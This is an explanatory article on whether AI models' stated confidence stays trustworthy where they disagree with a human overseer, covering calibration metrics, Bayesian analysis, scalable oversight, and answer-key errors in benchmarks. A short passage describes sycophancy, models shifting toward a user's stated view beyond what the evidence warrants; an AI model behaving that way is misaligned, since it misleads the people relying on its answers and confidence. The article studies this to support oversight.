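# Checking Model Confidence Against What the Human Overseer Believed

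## What calibration is and who the overseer is

Calibration is the agreement between how sure a predictor is and how often it is right. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Researchers hold AI models to the same standard because a model can attach a probability to almost any answer, and people use that probability to decide whether to act on the answer.

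*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a finance task as typical of regulated work. An associate at an investment firm must determine whether a fund may buy more of an asset it already holds. The answer depends on which version of the fund's mandate is in force, a clause in that mandate limiting concentrated positions, and the fund's latest valuation. Suppose the associate reads the documents and concludes that the fund may not buy, but a model with access to the same folder answers that it may and reports 90% confidence. The associate must then decide whether to defer to the model.

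Before relying on the model's 90%, the associate would want to know how often the model is right when it reports 90%, which anyone can measure by checking its past answers. But that rate is an average over all cases, and the associate more specifically needs to know how often the model is right when it reports 90% and a competent person has just concluded the opposite. That share may be much lower than 90%, or higher.

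The associate is the overseer in this example. An overseer is any person, group or weaker model that labels, judges or supervises a model's answers. The overseer's belief is the answer the overseer favors before seeing the model's. Disagreement cases are the questions on which the two answers differ.

### Confidence and how to score it

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. For yes/no questions, it is sometimes easier to track the probability of "yes" instead, so a model that is 90% sure of "no" has a confidence of 10%.

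*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes several sources of a language model's confidence: the probabilities it computes for each piece of text it writes, the confidence it states in words when asked, and signals such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another. An overseer normally sees only the text, so stated confidence is usually the one that matters, but it is somewhat unreliable. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) held two models' answers fixed and changed only the wording of the request for a confidence score. The scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% confidence threshold.

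A model has good overall calibration if a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p are right. Sánchez gave models a 102-item quiz on reading values from images of charts and tables. A user would have seen almost the same average confidence from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (97.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (97.8%), but GPT-5.6 Sol got 97.1% of the items right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84.3%.

Averages like these can hide errors at particular levels of confidence, so researchers usually draw a reliability diagram. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, then plot the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

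Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by how many answers it holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here M is the number of bins, N the number of answers, n_m the number in bin m, acc_m the share of those that are right, and conf_m their average confidence. An invented example with 100 answers and three bins:

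| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 70–85% | 30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 85–100% | 50 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.045 |

The ECE is 0.08. The model's average confidence (82%) exceeds its accuracy (77%) by only 5 points because the middle bin errs in the opposite direction, and a plain average lets the errors offset each other. ECE prevents this between bins but not within a bin. It also depends on where the analyst draws the bin edges, which papers rarely justify.

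The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the model's confidence and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81. Because the difference is squared, a model cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. If an answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected score for reporting p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

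*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-choice questions, some of them deliberately unknowable. Its baseline was a Brier score of 0.1875, which is what someone would get by guessing every answer and honestly reporting 25% confidence. Five models scored worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105.

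### Calibrated and nearly useless

A model can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be almost no help. If it answers 80% of questions correctly and reports 80% confidence every time, its ECE is zero. But the associate in the opening example would learn the model's general track record and nothing about the purchase in question.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared such a constant predictor with real ones in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They wanted a score that could decide which of a small language model's answers to accept automatically and which to send to a human reviewer. Their best method was a simple classifier that read the model's internal state. With the cut-off at 50%, the classifier accepted 76% of the right answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were right. Yet its ECE was a poor 0.22, against 0.00 for the constant predictor, and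 the two tied even on the Brier score, at 0.16.

An old decomposition of the Brier score, due to Murphy, explains the tie:

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability error measures miscalibration as the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level departs from the overall accuracy, and so how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers (the base rate); with 80% right, it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The constant predictor has no reliability error and no resolution, so it scores 0.16. The classifier separated right answers from wrong ones well, but its confidence levels were inaccurate, and the two effects nearly cancelled.

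Poor resolution is the worse of the two faults. Someone with enough scored answers can correct confidence numbers that are consistently too high or too low, but can't recover a ranking if every answer is marked 80. Real models tend towards this problem. When Alves and Vermeersch had the language model state its confidence along with each answer, it used only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers. Its ECE looked good at 0.07, but its resolution was close to zero.

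### Belief, label and truth

All of these scores require someone to decide which answers were right, and it is easy to do this carelessly. In the fund example, the associate's belief is "no". If the associate types "no" into a spreadsheet that later serves as training or test data, that entry is a label and the associate is a labeler. Both the belief and the label are separate from whether the mandate actually permits the purchase.

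A label can differ from a labeler's belief because the labeler made a slip or was outvoted in a majority vote. It can also differ from the truth. Meyer and colleagues found both trivial and substantive cases when they checked by hand every answer marked wrong under a trivia dataset's key. The answer "Hazell" was marked wrong because the key had "James Hazell". The key also listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, so a model that answered eight was marked wrong, though Meyer and colleagues judged it correct. After they corrected the labels and dropped one disputed question about the origin of French fries, measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for one model and from 88% to 92% for the other. Apparent calibration also improved. The study is small, with 99 questions per model, but in any dataset a confident right answer that is marked wrong will look like overconfidence.

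If the test labels simply record the overseer's beliefs, the model counts as wrong every time it disagrees with the overseer, so its measured accuracy in those cases is zero no matter how much data is collected. Scoring the model's confidence in those cases requires a reference answer, which is an answer treated as true that someone has established independently of the overseer's belief.

### Whether the model knows what the overseer thinks

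In the opening example, the model had not been given the associate's view. Its 90% reflected the documents and whatever it had learned in training, and no one noticed the disagreement until someone compared the two answers.

If the associate had written "I don't think the fund can buy this, do you agree?", the model would have been responding to both the documents and the associate. It could then reasonably move somewhat towards the associate's view, since a competent person's opinion is evidence. Moving further than that evidence warrants is sycophancy, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note can increase with training on human feedback. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, in the conversations it studied, the probability models gave to their own answer being true changed mainly when the other party contradicted them, and hardly changed when the other party agreed or asked again.

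A model's report of 90% confidence before it is given the overseer's view is different evidence from a report of 90% afterwards, even on the same question. If the model switches to the overseer's answer after being given it, the question no longer counts as a disagreement, and anyone who counts only the remaining disagreements will miss the switch.

### Why disagreement decides whether supervision helps

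The associate could, with time, work through the mandate and find the right answer, but overseers will not always be able to do this. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. To study this problem before such systems were common, the researchers used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed. They pick a task where the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts judge how well they did only at the end.

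An overseer who chooses between their own answer and a model's can benefit only where the two disagree. In an invented example, an overseer and a model each answer 1,000 yes/no questions and agree on 850. The overseer's choice can't change those 850 answers, even where both are wrong. Exactly one of them is right on each of the other 150 questions, the model on 90 and the overseer on 60. An overseer who always keeps their own answer gains nothing from the model. One who always defers to the model gets 30 more right, but adds nothing to the model's output. One who could tell which answer was right would get all 150, which is 60 more than the model alone and 90 more than the overseer alone.

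The model's confidence is one of the few things that could help the overseer tell them apart, provided it is trustworthy on those 150 questions. Good overall calibration does not guarantee this, because the 850 agreed cases dominate the average. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) also point out in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* that overconfidence on one kind of question can cancel underconfidence on another.

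### How well calibrated leading models are

Developers publish little about their models' calibration, so the figures come mostly from outside researchers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. One of the better figures is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) had 19 language models classify texts by features such as emotion, politeness and misinformation, and state their confidence each time. Opus 5 had a median ECE of 0.066 across 15 tasks, which means that on the middle task its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 6.6 percentage points on average.

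That is a respectable result, but it would be a mistake to assume it holds for other work, because a model's calibration depends on the questions it is given. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometry. It put its chance of resolving them at 62% on average and resolved 10%. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident when identifying who wrote public texts. It was right 27% of the time but had claimed only 17.5%.

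The 0.066 gives no information about disagreement cases, because it pools the items on which a human annotator would have sided with Opus 5 and the items on which one would not. Ibrahim and Zaki also state that they scored every model against a single agreed label per item, on subjects where trained annotators disagree among themselves. Opus 5 took a penalty whenever it contradicted that label, even if the label was wrong.

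## How good overall calibration can hide errors where model and overseer disagree

Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-choice questions, reports 90% confidence on every one, and gets 900 right. Its overall calibration is perfect. An overseer answers the same questions without seeing the model's answers and agrees with the model on 750 of them. In this invented example, the model's right answers fall unevenly:

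| | Questions | Model right | Share right | Error in the reported 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer agrees | 750 | 735 | 98% | 8 points too low |
| Overseer disagrees | 250 | 165 | 66% | 24 points too high |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | none |

Where the two agree, the overseer is right on the same 735 questions as the model. The overseer is also right on the 85 disagreements that the model got wrong, for a total of 820, or 82%. The overseer is therefore competent but somewhat less accurate than the model.

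The two errors cancel because the agreed cases are three times as numerous and the error there is a third of the size. If d is the share of questions in disagreement, p the reported confidence, and acc the model's accuracy in each group, good overall calibration requires only that

$$(1-d)\,(\text{acc}_{\text{agree}} - p) + d\,(\text{acc}_{\text{disagree}} - p) = 0$$

The less often the model and overseer disagree, the larger the error that good overall calibration can hide on the questions where they do. If they disagree on 25% of questions, each point of underconfidence where they agree offsets three points of overconfidence where they disagree, and if they disagree on 10%, it offsets nine.

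This error doesn't always change what the overseer should do. In the example, the model is still right more often than the overseer when the two disagree, by 165 cases to 85. The error matters when one mistake is worse than the other. In the fund case from the opening, a forbidden purchase is probably worse than a missed one. If the model's "may buy" has a 90% chance of being right, buying makes sense as long as a forbidden purchase is less than nine times as bad as a missed one. At 66%, the limit is about twice as bad. Between those limits, an associate who trusts the 90% will buy when they shouldn't.

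### Deriving the drop from Bayes' rule

The drop from 90% to 66% needs no flaw in the model beyond its lack of the overseer's opinion. Let b be the chance that the model is right and a the chance that the overseer is right, and assume that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. On a two-choice question, they disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. The model is the one who is right with probability b(1 − a), and the overseer is with probability (1 − b)a. Therefore

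$$P(\text{model right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{b(1-a)}{b(1-a) + (1-b)a}$$

With b = 0.9 and a = 0.82, this is 0.162 / (0.162 + 0.082), or about 66%.

The result is easier to see in odds. The model's odds of being right are 9 to 1, and the overseer's are about 4.6 to 1. When they disagree, dividing the model's odds by the overseer's gives odds of about 2 to 1 that the model is right. When they agree, multiplying the two gives about 41 to 1, or 98%.

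Holding the model at 90% and varying the overseer's accuracy gives:

| Overseer's accuracy | Questions in disagreement | Model right when they agree | Model right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 42% | 93% | 86% |
| 70% | 34% | 95% | 79% |
| 82% | 24% | 98% | 66% |
| 90% | 18% | 99% | 50% |
| 95% | 14% | 99% | 32% |

If the overseer is guessing, their disagreement is no evidence against the model's answer, which is still 90% likely to be right. If the overseer is as accurate as the model, the answer is only 50% likely to be right when they disagree. So the same model's 90% confidence can be trustworthy when it contradicts a layperson and badly overconfident when it contradicts an expert. Most real models report more than one level of confidence, so the formula applies to each level separately, with a as the overseer's accuracy on the questions at that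 level.

### How large the hidden error can be

Errors are often not independent, and without assuming independence, overall calibration rules out very little. Say the model and overseer disagree on 100 of the 1,000 questions. The model could be wrong on all 100, right on the other 900, and still perfectly calibrated at 90%. The overseer would then be right on every question, and the model's advice would be harmful every time it contradicted them. The model can be wrong on every disagreement whenever disagreements are no more common than its errors. In the main example, with 250 disagreements and 100 errors, the model must be right on at least 150 of those disagreements, or 60%.

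Knowing the overseer's accuracy helps more. Agreed questions add equally to both scores, so the whole difference between the scores comes from the disagreements. For two-choice questions that gives an exact result with no assumption about independence:

$$P(\text{model right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b-a}{2d}$$

In the main example, the model is right on 0.5 + 0.08/0.5, or 66%, of the questions where it and the overseer disagree. A model with 90% accuracy and an overseer with 82% accuracy could disagree on as few as 80 questions, with the model right on all of them, or on as many as 280, with the model right on 64%. The main example's 66% is therefore close to the worst case for those two accuracies.

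### Models that are too timid when they contradict the overseer

A model can also be underconfident when it disagrees with the overseer. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on 1,000 two-choice questions and gets 800 right. The overseer agrees with the model on 800 questions, of which the model gets 620 right, and disagrees on 200, of which the model gets 180 right. The model is right in 90% of the disagreements but still reports 80% confidence. The overseer's accuracy is 64%, so under independence the formula would have given the model 69% accuracy in these cases.

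The difference comes from shared errors. The model and the overseer are both wrong on 180 questions, perhaps because both absorbed the same popular misconception, so the overseer also makes most of the model's mistakes. When the model disagrees with the overseer, it has usually avoided the misconception. An overseer who discounted the model's confidence whenever it contradicted them would be discounting its best advice.

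Some real data lean this way. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with 420 online workers on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deceptive AI behavior. The model was right 68.9% of the time and the workers' majority answer 49.9%. The workers were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, compared with the 15.5% expected if their errors were independent. Part of that gap arises because some datasets were hard for everyone and others easy for everyone, but independence within each dataset would still predict about 12%. If all these figures describe the same questions, the model was right on about 76% of those that exactly one side got right, which is higher than its overall accuracy. However, many questions had more than two possible answers, so the 76% leaves out disagreements in which both were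 wrong.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, also found shared errors. GPT-5's errors in predicting the results of 43 social science experiments had a correlation of 0.216 with those of human forecasters. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation was 0.963, but that figure is hard to interpret. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two people who answer 50% to every yes/no question have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The human forecasts also had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 they would have had by answering 50% every time.

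Shared errors are a particular concern when the overseer is also a model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) argues that human mistakes on easy questions tend to be occasional slips, so the assumption that errors are independent is easier to defend there.

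### When the problem vanishes

A model's confidence stays accurate when the overseer disagrees if the model reports the true probability given its information and the overseer's belief adds nothing to that information. Suppose the overseer works from the same documents as the model and reaches the same answers, except for random slips on 100 of the 1,000 questions. The slips are unrelated to which answers are right, so the model is right on 90 of those 100, the same rate as on the rest. The overseer is right on 810 of the 900 agreed questions and 10 of the 100 disputed ones. The overseer's overall accuracy is 82%, as in the main example, but here the model's 90% confidence is accurate in disagreement cases.

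Applying the Bayes formula here would wrongly cut the 90% to 66%. The formula treats the overseer's answer as new, independent evidence, but the model's confidence already accounts for everything that answer is based on. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that an existing method for combining human and model predictions makes the same assumption and so counts evidence twice. Even if the model reports the true probabilities, the combined probabilities are wrong. When they tested the method on image classification with real human answers, the best-calibrated version of the model never produced the best combined predictions.

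The condition can be written for yes/no questions, with c as the model's confidence in "yes" and h as the overseer's belief. Overall calibration requires P(yes | c) = c. Conditional calibration requires

$$P(\text{yes} \mid c, h) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and } h$$

It therefore amounts to overall calibration plus the requirement that, among cases with the same confidence, the overseer's belief adds no information about the answer. The overseer may still know something about the answer, but the model's confidence already reflects it.

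Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that a model that reports the true probability given its own information can still be miscalibrated at particular levels of the human's confidence if the human has more information. They also looked at existing data from people who judged questions before seeing a classifier's confidence. One task was to decide from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. When cases were grouped by the person's and the classifier's confidence in "yes", the share of "yes" was 30 percentage points lower in one group than in another with lower confidences. With conditional calibration, that share would have tracked the classifier's confidence. On a task about dating paintings, the largest reversal was only 6 points. The overall calibration errors barely reflected this difference,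 at 0.109 for the census task and 0.084 for the paintings. However, each task had only about 32 distinct questions, so a handful of them could account for the 30-point reversal.

### Missing information and distorted reporting

A model can fail this condition for different reasons that call for different remedies. Sometimes the model lacks information that the overseer has. Suppose the associate phoned the fund's administrator this morning and learned that the valuation in the folder is out of date. The model's 90% might be exactly right for someone with only the folder. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example: a doctor notices how a patient reacts to touch, which is hard to encode as input to a model. Reworking the same inputs can't fix the model's confidence in these cases. Someone has to give the model the new fact or adjust its confidence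 in light of the overseer's belief.

In other cases the model has the information but reports a number that doesn't reflect it. The model in the main example reports 90% on every question, including many where its inputs might justify 98% or 60%. Alves and Vermeersch's small language model had a milder version of this fault, since its internal state predicted its accuracy better than its stated confidence did. Sycophancy and training on labels that are sometimes wrong can also distort confidence. Distorted reporting can in principle be fixed without the overseer's help.

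In an intermediate case, the inputs contain the evidence but the model never extracted it. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) makes this point about human experts, who may have information the inputs lack, apply a rule that no model of the kind in use can express, or do both.

### Testing whether the overseer knows something more

An overseer can be much less accurate than a model and still have information the model lacks, so comparing their accuracy can't show whether the overseer has any. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a more direct test, which pairs cases with identical inputs and swaps the expert's answers within each pair. If the expert uses nothing beyond those inputs, a swap is as likely to improve the answers as to worsen them, so swaps that mostly worsen them show that the expert has extra information.

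They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals commonly assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The physicians' decisions to admit or discharge were right 55% of the time, judged by whether the patient later needed urgent treatment, was readmitted or died. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. Yet in 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score, swapping the physicians' two decisions would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed one in only 2 (p < 0.001). The physicians evidently used something outside the score, possibly whether the patient was taking blood thinners. The 55% figure also understates their skill, because they were deliberately cautious. They admitted 99% of the patients who turned out to need it,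 while the score rule would have admitted 73%.

The test shows that extra information exists but not how useful it is, since most swaps made no difference. The meaning of a positive result also depends on what counts as the inputs. Alur and colleagues point out that the inputs can be simply a model's prediction. The test then checks the further requirement of conditional calibration, that the overseer's belief adds nothing to the model's confidence. A positive result in this version could come from missing information or from distortion, whereas one with the full inputs held fixed points to missing information. Running both versions would separate the two causes, but exact matching is impractical when the input is a folder of documents or an image, because no two cases are alike.

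Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, avoid this problem by grouping cases that look the same to a chosen set of models. Eight leading algorithms for detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung on X-rays all answered "yes" for 148 of 500 patients. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition, so the algorithms were right 72% of the time. Among the patients in this group for whom a radiologist answered "no", the algorithms were right only 49%, 59% or 47% of the time, depending on which of three radiologists it was. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so the algorithms had missed information in the image. However, the reference answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so habits that radiologists share could be counted as correct, making the three look more accurate than they were.

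In another experiment from the same paper, people looked at photos of groups who had attempted an escape room and guessed whether each group had got out. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, and an algorithm using 33 features of each photo was right 72.2%. But at every level of the algorithm's prediction, the human guesses still helped predict the outcome, so the algorithm was not conditionally calibrated. The algorithm used only those features, not the photos themselves, and human guesses might add less to the predictions of a current model that used the photos.

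## Recording the overseer's belief and establishing the true answer

Checking a model's confidence at each level of the overseer's belief requires a record of what the overseer thought about each question before seeing the model's answer. It also requires a reference answer that depends on neither the overseer nor the model. Benchmarks rarely include both kinds of data.

### Asking the overseer first

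In the fund example, the associate would write down "no, 80% sure" before opening the model's reply, because reading it could change the associate's mind. In the previous section's main example, the model was right on 165 of the 250 disagreements and the overseer on 85. Suppose the overseer records a belief only after reading the model's answers, and by then has switched to the model's answer on 100 of the 165 questions where it was right and 20 of the 85 where it was wrong. The records would then show 130 disagreements, with the model right on 50% of them rather than 66%. If the overseer were persuaded mostly by the model's mistakes, the figure would be too high instead. Nobody can correct for this later, because the data don't record which answers the overseer switched.

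The overseer's probability should be recorded as well as their answer, because a model that answers "yes" contradicts a much stronger belief when the overseer is 99% sure of "no" than when they are 55% sure. For yes/no questions, the simplest method is to record the overseer's probability of "yes" and sort it into a few levels, such as five bands of 20 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, five levels leave an average of 200 questions each, which the analyst must then divide again by the model's confidence, so finer levels would soon leave too few questions in each group. The analyst should fix the levels before looking at the results, since moving a boundary afterwards can make a gap appear or disappear.

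The overseer doesn't need to be well calibrated. Conditional calibration uses the overseer's stated confidence only to group cases, then compares the model's confidence with the share of right answers in each group. If an overseer is right 70% of the time when claiming 90% confidence, the cases at 90% still form a usable group. But pooling cases from a cautious overseer and a brash one blurs the groups, because the same number means different things for each.

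### Majority votes and stand-in models

Many datasets have several labelers per question but keep only the majority answer. This hides whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2, and it makes the overseer a group instead of an individual. If five labelers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. By the Bayes formula in the previous section, a model with 90% accuracy would be right in 79% of its disagreements with one labeler but only 64% of its disagreements with the majority. Applying the 64% figure to a single employee would lead that employee to trust the model too little. Keeping each labeler's own answer avoids this problem.

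Researchers also use a weaker model in place of a human. It costs little to run and can give a probability for thousands of questions without access to the stronger model's output. However, language models tend to make the same errors, so the stronger model's confidence may look trustworthy, or even too low, where the two differ. A weaker model also has only the same folder as the stronger one, while a human overseer could phone the fund's administrator. A good result with a weaker model is therefore weak evidence about human overseers. The weaker model's probabilities may also be too coarse to sort by. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, a small model used only eight distinct values.

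### Labels that are mostly right

It is tempting to let the overseer's own labels serve as the truth when they are good. Suppose that 10,000 two-choice questions have labels that are right 95% of the time, that the model is right 97% of the time, and that their errors are independent:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 9,215 | 485 |
| Model wrong | 285 | 15 |

The model and the labels disagree on 770 questions, and the model is right on 485 of them, or 63%. Scoring against the labels counts all 770 as model errors, which gives an accuracy of 92.3%. If the model reports 97% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated overall but looks about 5 points overconfident when scored against the labels. On the 770 disagreements, it is overconfident by 34 points, but scoring against the labels would give 97 points.

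A better model makes the distortion worse. If the model were right 99% of the time, there would be 590 disagreements, and the label would be wrong in 495 of them, or 84%. So as models improve, errors in the answer key make up a growing share of what benchmarks count as model errors. (Wrong labels do separate damage when developers train on them.)

### What audits of answer keys have found

Even school-level tests contain such errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports label errors in fifteen benchmarks. In one math word problem, Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there. The answer key gives 9 as the number he brought, but the correct answer is 6.

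For *TheoPhysEval*, Ramesh Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists and compared AI agents' answers with the physicists' own. The researchers first marked several of the correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong, though they don't say how many. When they went back to the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution in each of these cases. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

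Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, ran a larger audit. Physicists reviewed 250 questions from four benchmarks on which the original grading had rejected the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They found the model at fault in 12:

| Benchmark | Rejected questions | Faulty question or key | Right answer misgraded | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
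| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Most of the misgraded answers were in a different form from the key. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. One of the faulty keys gave −√2 for a ratio that can't be negative. The question's author had made an arithmetic error in the last step, and the model's answer of 2 − √2 was right.

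These figures may make the model look somewhat better than it is. The reviewers were physics PhD students who saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review along with the key. Two of them reviewed 196 of the questions and chose different categories for 56. They disagreed about whether the model was wrong on 22 of those, and on the other 34 they disagreed only about whether the question or the grading was at fault.

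HLE-Physics is part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a 2,500-question test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI assembled from nearly 1,000 expert contributors. The way questions were selected helps explain why so many have wrong answer keys. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organizers let a question through only if leading models failed to give the contributor's answer. A question with a wrong key almost always passes this filter. If contributors submitted 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models could solve 80% of the questions, the filter would remove 760 of the 950 questions with right keys and almost none of the other 50. The share of wrong keys would rise from 5% to about 21%. Human experts reviewed the remaining questions, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam"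 chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to check the answer fully.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, estimated HLE's error rate at about 29% for chemistry and biology, and the benchmark's makers arrived at 18% after their own check. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, confirming 668 without changes, revising 1,143 and classing 689 as uncertain. Some of the 1,143 needed fixes only to the worked solution, so they don't amount to a 46% error rate.

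Zhai and colleagues also measured how the corrections affected calibration. On questions where they had changed the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error (measured with a variant of ECE that gives extra weight to large gaps) fell from 63 to 28 points. More than half of its apparent miscalibration on those questions had come from errors in the benchmark. After the corrections, it scored higher on the revised questions than on the test as a whole, where it got 43%. Wrong answer keys among the uncertain questions could explain that difference, but the revisers also consulted answers proposed by models, which may have biased some corrections towards answers models tend to give.

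When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is a reason to recheck the key, but a poor reason to change it. In the cybersecurity benchmarks that *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers, researchers flagged questions where at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key had a different one. An automated verifier checked about 1,000 of the flagged keys and found 24% of them wrong and 65% right.

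### Settling the disputed questions

The most widely applicable way to find out who was right is to ask further experts. In a careful version, each expert works out an answer before seeing the model's and the overseer's, then compares them in random order without being told which is the model's. An expert who knows which answer is the model's may defer to it or distrust it, and either attitude affects the reference answers. Medical researchers have the same concern, and a checklist in UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* includes an item on whether the people who established the true diagnosis were blind to the result of the test under study.

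Audits of AI benchmarks have only partly met this standard. For two further benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, but assigned only one reviewer to each problem. Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams independently propose repairs, and other experts then chose between the proposals or combined them.

Adjudicators make mistakes too. Suppose the model is right in a share t of its disagreements on two-choice questions, and an adjudicator identifies the right side with probability r, whichever side that is. The share of disagreements in which the adjudicator finds for the model is

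$$m = t\,r + (1-t)(1-r)$$

With t = 63% and r = 90%, m is about 60%. Random mistakes pull the result towards 50%, so the model and the overseer look more evenly matched than they are. An analyst who knows r, perhaps from test questions with known answers, can solve for t. No correction this simple works when the adjudicators share the overseer's habits, as may have happened with the radiologists in the previous section, because their mistakes then favor one side.

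Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion. Examples are whether a forecast event happened and whether the bleeding patients in Alur and colleagues' study later needed urgent treatment. But the overseer's decision can change the outcome. If doctors admit and treat a patient early, the patient may never develop the emergency that would have shown that the doctors were right. Many questions also have no informative outcome. The fund's profit or loss on its purchase isn't evidence of whether the mandate allowed it, though a regulator's ruling would be.

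In mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, which makes them especially useful where a model knows more than any available adjudicator. OpenAI's 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which Ramesh Chandra and colleagues cite, came with a formal proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Disagreements also stay unsettled when no proof is found, so if a model tends to produce proofs only for claims it got right, its accuracy on the settled disagreements will overstate its accuracy on all of them.

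### Rechecking only the disagreements

Adjudicating only the cases where the answers differ saves work, but it can bias estimates of accuracy. In medical testing, this shortcut is called discrepant analysis. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* describes how researchers run further tests on specimens that are positive on a new test and negative on the reference test, reclassify those that the further tests confirm as positive, and recalculate the new test's accuracy. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* reports that the resulting bias usually makes the new test look better than it is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives special attention to the practice and its problems in its guidance on diagnostic tests.

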